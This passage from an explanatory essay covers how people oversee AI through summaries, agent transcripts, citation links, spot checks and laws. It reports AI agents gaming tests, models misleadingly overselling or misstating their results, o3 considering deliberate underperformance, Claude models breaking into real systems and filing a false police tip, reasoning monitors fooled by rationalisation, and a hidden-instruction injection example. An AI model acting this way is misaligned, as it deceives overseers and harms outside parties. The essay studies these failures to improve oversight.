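Keeping the lower-level summaries makes spot checks practical. A reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it back through the lower-level summaries to the book. With three rounds, this means reading at most about 4,500 words, less than 5% of a typical book in the collection. To catch the false proposal, the reader would also have to read the pages around the original passage, because the passage alone misled the model. Checking a random sample of the lowest-level summaries against the book would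 show how often the model makes such mistakes.

Spot checks are much worse at finding themes that build up slowly. Wu and colleagues give the example of small signs of love or resentment scattered through a book, each too minor to mention in a chapter summary. Every chapter summary could pass a check against its chapter, and the summary of the whole book could still leave out what the story was about.

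## Overseeing AI agents through summaries of their records

People who give an AI agent a long task often read only its final report. The raw evidence of what the agent did is its *transcript*, the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Many transcripts, like the books in OpenAI's experiment, are too long for people to check in full, so AI now does most of the reading.

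### What a transcript contains

A transcript begins with the agent's instructions and a description of its tools, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. The model then writes some reasoning, takes an action such as searching the web or editing a file, and gets back a result or an error message, which it uses to decide what to do next. It may repeat these steps a few times or thousands of times. The transcript ends with the agent's final answer and, in a test, the grade and the reasons for it.

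A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour. If 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read, 300,000 take about 15 hours. Much of that text is code and computer output, which is slower to read than a story.

Companies also have far too many transcripts for people to read. For a review it published in September 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Software first flagged 9.2 million that contained signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 75 years of full-time work.

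### How Docent leads from a question to a passage

Transluce's tool for searching transcripts is called Docent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent cheated on a set of tests. Transluce and its page *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors* describe roughly these steps:

1. The evaluator turns the question into a *rubric*, a written description of the behaviour to look for. Deleting a failing test might count as cheating, for example, while fixing a spelling mistake in it might not.
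2. A database query selects the runs to examine, such as all those that passed.
3. An AI model reads each selected transcript separately and notes whether it matches the rubric.
4. Another step sorts the matches into groups, so the evaluator can see which kinds of cheating are common.
5. The evaluator clicks on a match to see where it occurs in the transcript and why the AI thinks it counts.

Docent lays out these steps in an *analysis plan*, a feature that dates from June 2026 (Transluce, *Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026). Anyone who doubts a claim in the final report can use the plan to trace it back to the runs behind it. But Transluce warns that each step can cite only the material it received directly. If one step writes notes on 500 transcripts and the next condenses those notes into a report, the report can cite the notes but not the transcripts, so the evaluator has to go through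 the notes to reach the transcripts.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which an AI judge reads a transcript and writes a short analysis followed by one word, "cheating" or "legit". The judge is told to choose "cheating" when unsure. This makes sense for rare and serious behaviour, because a person can look at a false alarm and dismiss it but will never see a case the judge missed.

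Missed cases are also harder to measure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents on many tests, checked by hand a sample of the transcripts Docent had flagged. This shows how many of the flags were right. Estimating how many cases Docent missed would also have required reading transcripts it had not flagged.

One objection is that the AI judge needs checking too, perhaps by another AI, and so on without end. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. That is plausible for behaviour described in a rubric but less reassuring for behaviour nobody expected, which is why they also advise people to read some transcripts themselves before writing the rubric.

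### Test scores that transcripts reinterpreted

Evaluators usually report the share of tasks an agent completed. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that these averages can hide important details.

A score can make an agent look more capable than it is. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports eight cases in which agents found the correct answers online, either in a public copy of the test data or in a research paper, instead of working them out. The score counted these as successes. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center uses AI tools to find and fix such cheating in its own tests.

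People use a test score to predict how an agent will do on other work, so it matters how the agent got the score. An agent that found the answer key online may fail at a company whose problems have no answer key, even if looking up answers is a useful skill.

A score can also make agents look worse than they are. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline and an AI plays the customer. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often than the less capable ones. AI judges read the transcripts without knowing the grades, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a "correct" answer that broke the airline's own policy.

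With those tasks removed, the share of tasks that agents got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. It follows that agents had managed this on about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. Removing any tasks that agents fail will raise the score, so the result depends on whether the researchers were right that the tasks themselves were faulty.

The same transcripts also showed a weakness that couldn't be seen in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy. Both models are now old, and this comparison used only 13 tasks. Still, an airline that chose between them by score alone might have given many refunds that its policy didn't allow.

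### What two AI researchers left out of their reports

An agent's own report on its work is a summary by an interested party. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI models can invent a new way to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, to try to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their gains with those of a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

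| What a reader of the models' reports would have believed | What Epoch found |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's method improved on the existing one | It brought no improvement, and the apparent gain came from repeating runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's score reflected the quality of its method | Repeated runs had inflated it, and the fair figure was 15% of the human method's gain |
| The mechanisms that the reports described in detail produced the results | The mechanisms did little |
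| The methods were largely new | The models' own reasoning showed that they had built on existing work |

Repeating runs inflates a score because training involves chance. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and luck typically moves the result of each run up or down by about a point. The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5. A researcher who reports only that run appears to have gained a point and a half. (These numbers are invented.)

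Epoch found in the transcripts that both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention them at all.

According to Owen and Bye, the reports were not directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence could have found nothing wrong. The reader also needed facts about repeated runs and earlier methods, which the reports left out but the transcripts contained. Epoch could not tell whether the models had cheated deliberately, but the reports were misleading either way. Its researchers had to check every result, which used up some of the time that using AI for research is supposed to save.

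The newer GPT-6 Astra did better, but Epoch thinks this was mostly because the human invention was in its training data. The model searched the code for the invention's name while working, but its report did not mention the invention.

In other cases the agent's account is false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming through runs by Claude Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader seem wrong, but the code contained different numbers from the ones the model claimed to have used, and the difference mattered. The findings come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

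Severe cases seem to be much rarer in everyday work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on 8,600 real transcripts. AI judges found that coding agents had severely oversold their success in 1.8% of the transcripts from a public collection and 0.1% of those from Transluce's own staff. Epoch's models had failed at a very hard task, which probably gave them more to oversell. At the higher rate, a company that used agents for 1,000 tasks a week would still get about 18 seriously misleading reports each week.

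### The police tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. Claude wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, the page contained no description.

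Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. They said the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, but called the delay "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

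Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others from the company's tests and its own use of Claude. In some of them, Claude ran commands on outside servers or reached data that required a fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

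A summary could easily have hidden the problem. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. If an AI had summarised the run as "completed a contact form on a public website", the summary would have been true and sounded harmless. To notice the problem, a reader would have had to see the words Claude typed and the page it typed them into.

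#### The search that missed a break-in

Anthropic had found other cases late before the police tip. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search for runs with possible internet access, which produced about 141,000 transcripts to scan.

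That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found the mistake before METR began its investigation, because it had to assemble a complete set of records for an outsider.

Anthropic's much larger search of 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published that result 19 days before it found the police tip. A false tip is much less serious than a break-in, so the run could have been among those transcripts without appearing in the results. When an AI search finds nothing, people need to know which records it covered and what it was looking for.

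### Why companies summarise a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Several companies show users a summary of this text and withhold the original. OpenAI did so when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it used a separate model to summarise long reasoning, and described this as a way to prevent misuse. Google also shows summaries of Gemini's reasoning.

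The competitive reason is that rivals can use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models. The monitoring reason is that OpenAI wanted the model to reason freely. Training it to write only what users or the company would approve of could teach it to leave out thoughts a monitor should catch. But without that training, the reasoning may contain things a company doesn't want to show its customers. Hiding the reasoning from users can therefore help preserve those thoughts for monitoring, provided someone else can read it.

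Transcripts contain other sensitive material. Kirgis and colleagues expect companies to resist sharing transcripts because of trade secrets, privacy and the risk that test answers will leak into later models' training data. They suggest removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

A summary can leave out information that the manager from the product launch needs. Suppose an agent that is about to book the venue writes, "The safety test hasn't passed yet, but the user seems keen on the 20th, so I'll go ahead." A summary might reduce this to "Considered the schedule and confirmed the date". The manager would not learn from it that the safety test hadn't passed, and so could miss the chance to stop the booking.

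#### The evaluators' case for the original text

Kirgis and colleagues point out that signs of a model's intentions often appear in its reasoning before they appear in its actions. They cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose and then answered honestly. Its answer looked the same as one from a model that had never considered doing badly. In another case, o3 wrote that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" to avoid a possible penalty for doing too well on physics questions. Without that sentence, the model would have seemed poor at physics to the evaluators.

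An evaluator who gets only a summary has to hope that the summarising model recognised such a sentence as important and kept it.

Outside evaluators have had some access to the original records. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR received the full reasoning behind some of the model's answers. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, their assessment of the risks from Anthropic's models, together with an independent review by METR.

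METR's 2026 agreement with Anthropic about the break-ins goes further, letting METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic has also published the whole transcript of the incident it considers most worrying, so anyone can check its analysis of that case.

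All of this access depends on the company's consent. Bot Mutiny reports that after the police tip became public, Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed Anthropic's openness but called for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce builds the tools for such work, so it has an interest in promoting it. But when a company chooses which records to search and which to share, outsiders can't easily tell what it has overlooked, as the fourth break-in showed.

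### When the written reasoning is misleading

Even a model's full reasoning may not show why it acted as it did. In the most worrying break-in, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and fifteen systems installed it. Claude wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour.

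In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The researchers had changed the evidence shown to the model at points in the transcript and rerun it from there. If Claude had attacked only because it thought the systems were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have stopped it. Such signs made Claude more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

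The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic therefore thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. People rationalise in a similar way, but readers may be less alert to it in what looks like a direct record of a machine's thoughts.

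An AI reader can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one because they accepted the model's claim about the simulation. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Written reasoning can still be informative. In another of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the written reason did seem to matter. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers had to run experiments, which required the original transcripts and the ability to rerun the models.

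### The camera in the vault

So far agents have rarely damaged the evidence itself. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection, but it did not effectively erase evidence from its transcript or other logs in any of them. The catalogue can include only incidents that somebody discovered.

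An intact record may not be enough, as a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) suggests. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner watches through a camera and approves any plan that ends with the diamond on the screen. Usually that means the diamond is safe, but some plans could change what the camera sees, so that the picture still looks right after the diamond has gone. Extra cameras would help, but the owner would still be relying on camera images.

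The AI in the story may know that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train it to report what it knows. Rewarding answers that match the screen is not enough, because feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, as Friedl and colleagues later proved.

A transcript records what an agent's tools returned, not everything that happened in the world. The instructions for all four break-ins included the false statement that Claude had no internet access. Anyone who relied on that statement would have mistaken the attacks for harmless exercises. The owners of the real systems had their own records, which could have corrected the mistake.

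## Interfaces that link each claim to its source passage

An intact record helps only if people can find the part that bears on the claim they are checking, so developers have built interfaces that lead from a claim in an AI answer to its evidence. If the manager from the product launch wants to check the delivery date in the summary, the amount of work depends on which of the main designs the interface uses.

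| Design | What the manager gets | What the manager still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a page | The thread of 20 emails | Find the supplier's sentence and compare the dates |
| Link to the exact passage | The supplier's email, with the sentence highlighted | Compare the dates and read the sentences around it |
| Quotation copied by a program | The supplier's own words beside the claim | Compare the dates and decide whether the quotation is fair |
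| Forced stop | A box to confirm before the work can continue | Whatever the box asks for, which may be a single click |

A language model that writes out a quotation can change a word or invent the whole sentence. A program can prevent this by copying the words from the source or rejecting any quotation that doesn't match it, but the model can still pick words that mislead.

GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), was an early question-answering system that supported its answers with quotations. The model put each quotation in a special format so that a program could check it against the source, as in the debate experiments. People judged whether the quotation supported the answer, and the developers trained the model on those judgements. GopherCite could also decline to answer when its answer was unlikely to be good.

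Chatbots have since adopted links more visibly than quotations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that in mid-2024 ChatGPT gave no sources for 12 factual questions, even with web browsing allowed, while the AI search engine Perplexity gave five to ten per answer. By July 2025, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5, according to Ouyang and Narechania (2026) in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*. All nine chatbots they compared put references in the text of the answer, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one. Elicit, a research tool that extracts facts from scientific papers, goes further by showing the passages behind each answer (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *To Believe or Not To Believe*).

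### How often people follow the links

Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine chatbots and judge how accurate the answers were. Even with that instruction, the students seldom looked at the references. They looked at ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 for most chatbots.

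Larger experiments found similar behaviour. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. People moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. Doing so showed only a web address, so most of these checks were probably superficial. People also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because people check what they already doubt.

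In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 189 of 308 people never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. On average, people opened a source for about 26% of the answers that had any. In an earlier, smaller study by the same team, where people thought aloud as they worked, the rate was 64%. The tasks differed in other ways too, but Kim and colleagues note that thinking aloud can change how people behave. A company that watches a few users test its new citation feature may therefore overestimate how often customers will open sources.

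### Whether sources stop people accepting wrong answers

Seeing source links might make people more careful even if they rarely open them, or it might lead people to assume that somebody has already checked the answer. Kim and colleagues tested this with a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw some answers with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

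| What came with Theta's answer | People who agreed when Theta was right | People who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources on their own cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but more than two thirds of people still accepted the wrong answer. Sources also slightly raised agreement with right answers, while explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong ones.

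When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source usually still got the answer wrong, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. They gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People chose for themselves whether to click, so part of this gap may come from differences between careful and careless participants.

Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. When an explanation contradicted itself, 30% of people rejected the wrong answer, compared with 17% when it was consistent. A better AI would presumably contradict itself less often.

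In these results, adding an explanation to the sources lowered users' accuracy by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 6.5 points when the AI was right. If people behaved the same way with a more reliable AI, the explanation would increase the total number of correct answers once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time (8.7 ÷ 15.2). Current systems are right much more often than that on many factual questions. A company that wants the most correct answers would therefore include the explanation, even though its customers would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

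#### When the sources are bad

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI answers on topics such as vaccines, inflation and gun control to people from a sample of 4,927 US adults. Some people saw answers with reference links, which were either valid or invalid (for example, invented or broken). The links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

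People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so they were not ignoring the links. But the answer was the same whether or not the links supported it. The experiment therefore shows that adding links that don't support an answer makes people trust it more, but not that such links lead people to accept false answers they would otherwise have rejected.

Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants trusted answers less when some citations were replaced with web addresses from other people's questions. Participants saw only a number until they moved the mouse over it, so the lower ratings probably came from those who looked. About 42% of the people with citations looked at least once, and someone who found a nonsensical address may have trusted later answers less too. An address on the wrong subject is also easier to spot than an invented one on the right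 subject. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Kim and colleagues' encouraging result therefore depends on the quality of the sources. They warn that junk or broken links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. In a product with many citations that don't support their claims, links may not reduce overreliance as they did in this experiment.

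### Why an explanation is different from evidence

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to help because an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

Their example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that there is a way out, a person must either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. This works better for confirming that there is a way out than for ruling one out, because a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one.

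Suppose an AI classifies a customer review as fake and highlights the words that most influenced the result. A person can't tell from those words whether the reviewer ever bought the product. The person is likely to agree with the AI if the words look suspicious, and can easily think of a reason why it might be right even if they don't.

Fok and Weld listed 29 earlier results from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce it. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves classified which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already known. Doing better than either alone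 is also a demanding standard, and an explanation could help without meeting it.

Their argument fits Kim and colleagues' results fairly well. Theta's explanations gave people more to read but little they could test, whereas the sources came from outside Theta, so people could check its answers against them. But the low click rates show that many people won't check even when they can.

#### Passages compared with whole documents

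Irons and colleagues tested how much of the source people need to check a fact. Participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, after the researchers had replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible errors. In one article, for example, feeding predators cut their raids on birds' nests from 53% to 22%. In the false version, the result was a 35% rise in breeding success.

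One group had the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search program had selected for sharing the most relevant words with the AI's answer. A third saw an AI's explanation of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the whole article, but people with the explanations caught fewer errors.

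The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so it was partly arguing for a conclusion, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A more neutral instruction might have done less harm. The whole article may also be better than extracts for checking complicated facts, such as a study's main finding, where the evidence is spread over several paragraphs. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with extracts worked faster but missed more key information.

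#### Links to exact phrases

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes an even more precise design. GPT-4 summarised a doctor's note, split the summary into claims and matched each claim to words in the note. When the reader hovered over a claim, the matching words lit up beside it. In one case, the summary mentioned extra tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, while the linked words in the note described it as stable.

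Twenty people answered questions about summaries containing real errors made by GPT-4. With links from each claim to its source passage, they got 70% right and took 1.8 minutes per question, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without links. When experts had verified the summaries in advance, people got 90% right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People were about equally confident with and without links, so those without them had little idea how badly they were doing.

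This is the best evidence that precise links help people catch errors, but the conditions were favourable. The notes were only about 300 words long, and the questions directed people to the parts where the summary and the note disagreed, which readers at home would have to find themselves. When participants later read their own medical notes, some followed every link, others used the links to understand difficult passages, and only two mainly wanted to check the summary.

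Medical experts examined 159 of the links and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 were slightly off and 12 were wrong. GPT-4 created the links after it had written the summary, so they don't show where a claim came from. By Fok and Weld's argument, this does little harm as long as the linked text is enough to tell whether the claim is true.

### Tools for court cases and literature reviews

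Before a trial, lawyers question witnesses under oath in a *deposition*, and the transcript can run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that helps a lawyer check an AI summary of the transcript. An AI lists the facts in the transcript, with the page and line numbers for each. It then compares the list with the summary and marks each fact as present, partly present or missing. The lawyer can click a citation to jump to the cited lines.

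The prototype also rates the citations. In one example, the summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy. The tool marked the citation as insufficient because the cited lines contained the amount but not the words "life insurance", a gap that a lawyer who looked only for the number would have missed.

*JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for people without legal training who need to understand a Chinese court judgment. The tool turns the judgment into a summary, a timeline, a table of evidence and a diagram of the court's reasoning. Each item has an icon that opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph and highlights the text, with the surrounding paragraphs still visible.

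*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system from Tampere University in Finland that drafts literature reviews. The system stops for a researcher to approve the search plan, choose the papers and approve the final report, and it cannot continue until they do. A single confirmation is enough to pass each stop.

| Tool | What users said | What researchers measured |
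|---|---|---|
| Deposition tool | No user study | No user study |
| JudgmentLens, 16 people | Less effort and better understanding than with a PDF | 10.4 minutes per task instead of 14.7; test scores of 8.8 out of 10 instead of 7.8, which could be chance |
| CoSLR, 63 people | Easy to use; 35% reported high trust in AI summaries and reports without further checking | Nothing about how people checked |

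None of these studies shows that the tool helps people catch errors. Chen and colleagues' experiment could not test this, because they checked the facts and links against the judgments and corrected them before showing them to participants. Participants felt that they understood the decisions better, but the test could not confirm that they did.

Afterwards the participants rated the plain PDF as easier to verify (5.5 out of 7) than JudgmentLens (4.6), but 13 of the 16 ranked JudgmentLens first for checking sources efficiently. Both answers make sense because the judgment is the final authority and the links are a faster way to reach it. One participant said, "If I really wanted to understand why, I would definitely return to the judgment." Another complained that a link could open several passages at once, which they had to read through.

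The participants also tried a PDF together with the chatbot DeepSeek, and rated this combination lowest for verification (3.6). Some had to go through the judgment again to find the basis for the chatbot's answers. This part of the study used a different case and always came last, so tiredness or a harder case could have affected the ratings.

#### Stops that people can click through

After about 15 minutes with CoSLR, 22 of the 63 participants (35%) gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Some may have taken that phrase to mean checking beyond the compulsory stops. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether anyone skipped a check or measure how accurate CoSLR's reports were, so nobody can tell whether the trust was misplaced.

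The survey shows that people can place high trust in unchecked text even when a tool has compulsory stops. Participants who expected CoSLR to save them more time also tended to trust it more, which makes sense because careful checking would use up some of the time saved. Yet about 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to step in, and several asked for clearer links between the report and the papers.

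Other stops require more thought. *VArify* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI answers in food science, lists designs that delay the answer, ask for the person's own judgement first, or make the person consider the risks. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment in which such stops reduced overreliance, but people liked them less than easier designs. They suggest saving the most demanding stops for the most serious decisions. For example, a researcher might have to open a cited paper before approving a conclusion, but not before approving a search term.

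A company that judges its product by customer satisfaction will be tempted to let users approve work with a single click. This leaves a record of human approval, which can look like oversight even if nobody read anything.

### What random spot checks can find

Few people will open every link in a long report, but they can check a random sample, like the researcher who planned to test a new tool on two to four studies. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that k random checks find at least one error is

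1 − (1 − p)^k.

Xu and colleagues found that about 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews were unsupported. At that rate, a reader who checks 26 claims has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is unsupported. If only 0.1% of claims were unsupported, the reader would have to check 2,995 for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the reader needs to check about 3 ÷ p claims, where p is the proportion that are unsupported.

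After 26 checks without an error, a reader can be fairly sure that the tool gets fewer than 11% of claims wrong. But a tool that gets 5% wrong would pass the same test about a quarter of the time.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every error. If the reader catches only a third of them, as physicians did when reviewing AI-drafted messages, 81 checks are needed instead of 26. Errors also cluster in certain answers, so a reader learns more about a tool by checking 26 claims from 26 different answers than 26 claims from two.

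#### Why rare, targeted errors escape

Suppose a company has an AI summarise 10,000 documents from possible suppliers, and one supplier has hidden an instruction in its document that makes the AI misstate the supplier's safety record. Every other summary is accurate. Someone who checks 26 different summaries at random has a 0.26% chance of picking the bad one. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 9,500. The AI's error rate is only 0.01%, but the one error may decide who gets the contract.

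The company would do better to check the summary of whichever supplier it is about to choose. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) similarly suggested checking the citations critical to a paper themselves and leaving the less important ones to AI.

This works only if people know which claims are important. If the hidden instruction had made the AI play down a rival's strengths, the rival might never have reached the shortlist, and the company would have had no reason to check the summary of that rival. Random checks and checks on the biggest decisions catch different errors, so a careful company needs both.

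### What a link cannot show

A link starts from a claim, so there is nothing to click on for a fact that the AI left out. *Traceable Text* partly solves this by also linking the source back to the summary. Holding down a key highlights every part of the doctor's note that the summary covers, so the reader can see which parts have no link. This is practical for a note of 300 words. But the depositions that Farzi and colleagues used averaged about 3,760 lines, and most of a transcript that long would have no highlighting even if the summary were excellent.

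Their list of missing facts is more useful for a long document because it gives the lawyer specific items to consider. But an AI writes the list, so if it overlooks a witness's remark in the transcript, the remark won't be on the list. The lawyer may then take a list that looks complete as proof that nothing else matters.

Every link in a summary can also be correct while the summary connects the linked facts falsely. Suppose the manager's thread contains two true statements, that an engineer asked for a safety test and that the team moved the launch back a week. The summary reads, "The team moved the launch because of the safety test," but the team moved it because a colleague was on holiday. The manager could follow a link from each half of the sentence and find good support for both, even though no email supports the causal connection between them.

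*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI models are prone to drawing unsupported conclusions from true statements. The researchers gave 14 models sets of social media posts made from true fragments, selected and ordered to suggest a rumour without stating it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. One set of posts placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not establish the order of the deaths.

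Acceptance of the false connection stayed above 50% even when five AI analysts voted, or when another AI reviewed their reports together with the posts. The analysts had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence. The experiment tested AI models in a simulated feed, so it does not show how often people would make the same mistake. But a person who reads an AI's summary of such posts may see the false connection stated as fact.

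Hu and colleagues also tested a program that looks for a post that directly supports the claim and warns the model if there is none. The warnings improved the models' decisions about what to accept by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. A person can apply the same test by looking for a passage that states the connection itself. The test will also flag some sound conclusions, because a good summary often combines facts that no single passage brings together. For those, the reader has to open all the linked passages and check whether the conclusion follows.

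## Laws that require the original or the basis to stay available

Whether people can check an AI's claim usually depends on what its developer chose to build or disclose, but some laws now limit that choice. A law can give people a right to see the original by requiring someone to keep it or link to it. It can also require someone to compare the AI's version with the original before acting on it. The right helps only people who use it, and the duty to compare is hard to enforce because a signature doesn't show whether the signer read anything.

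| Law | Who must comply | What must stay available | Whether anyone must look | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 524, on police reports | Agencies that employ peace officers | The AI's first draft and a record of the footage behind it | The officer must review the report and sign it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| US rule on clinical decision support | Software makers who want to avoid regulation as a medical device | The basis for each recommendation | No | Law since 2016, with new guidance from January 2026 |
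| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Developers of high-risk AI, with related duties for organisations that use it | No specific document | People must oversee the system, and two must confirm some biometric matches | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK requirement for Google Search | Google | A clear route from an AI answer to the web content behind it | No | Google had to comply by 3 December 2026 |

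### Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

AI can draft a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer then reviews and finishes it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). This can save officers time, but the draft will miss anything that nobody said aloud, such as a man raising his hands.

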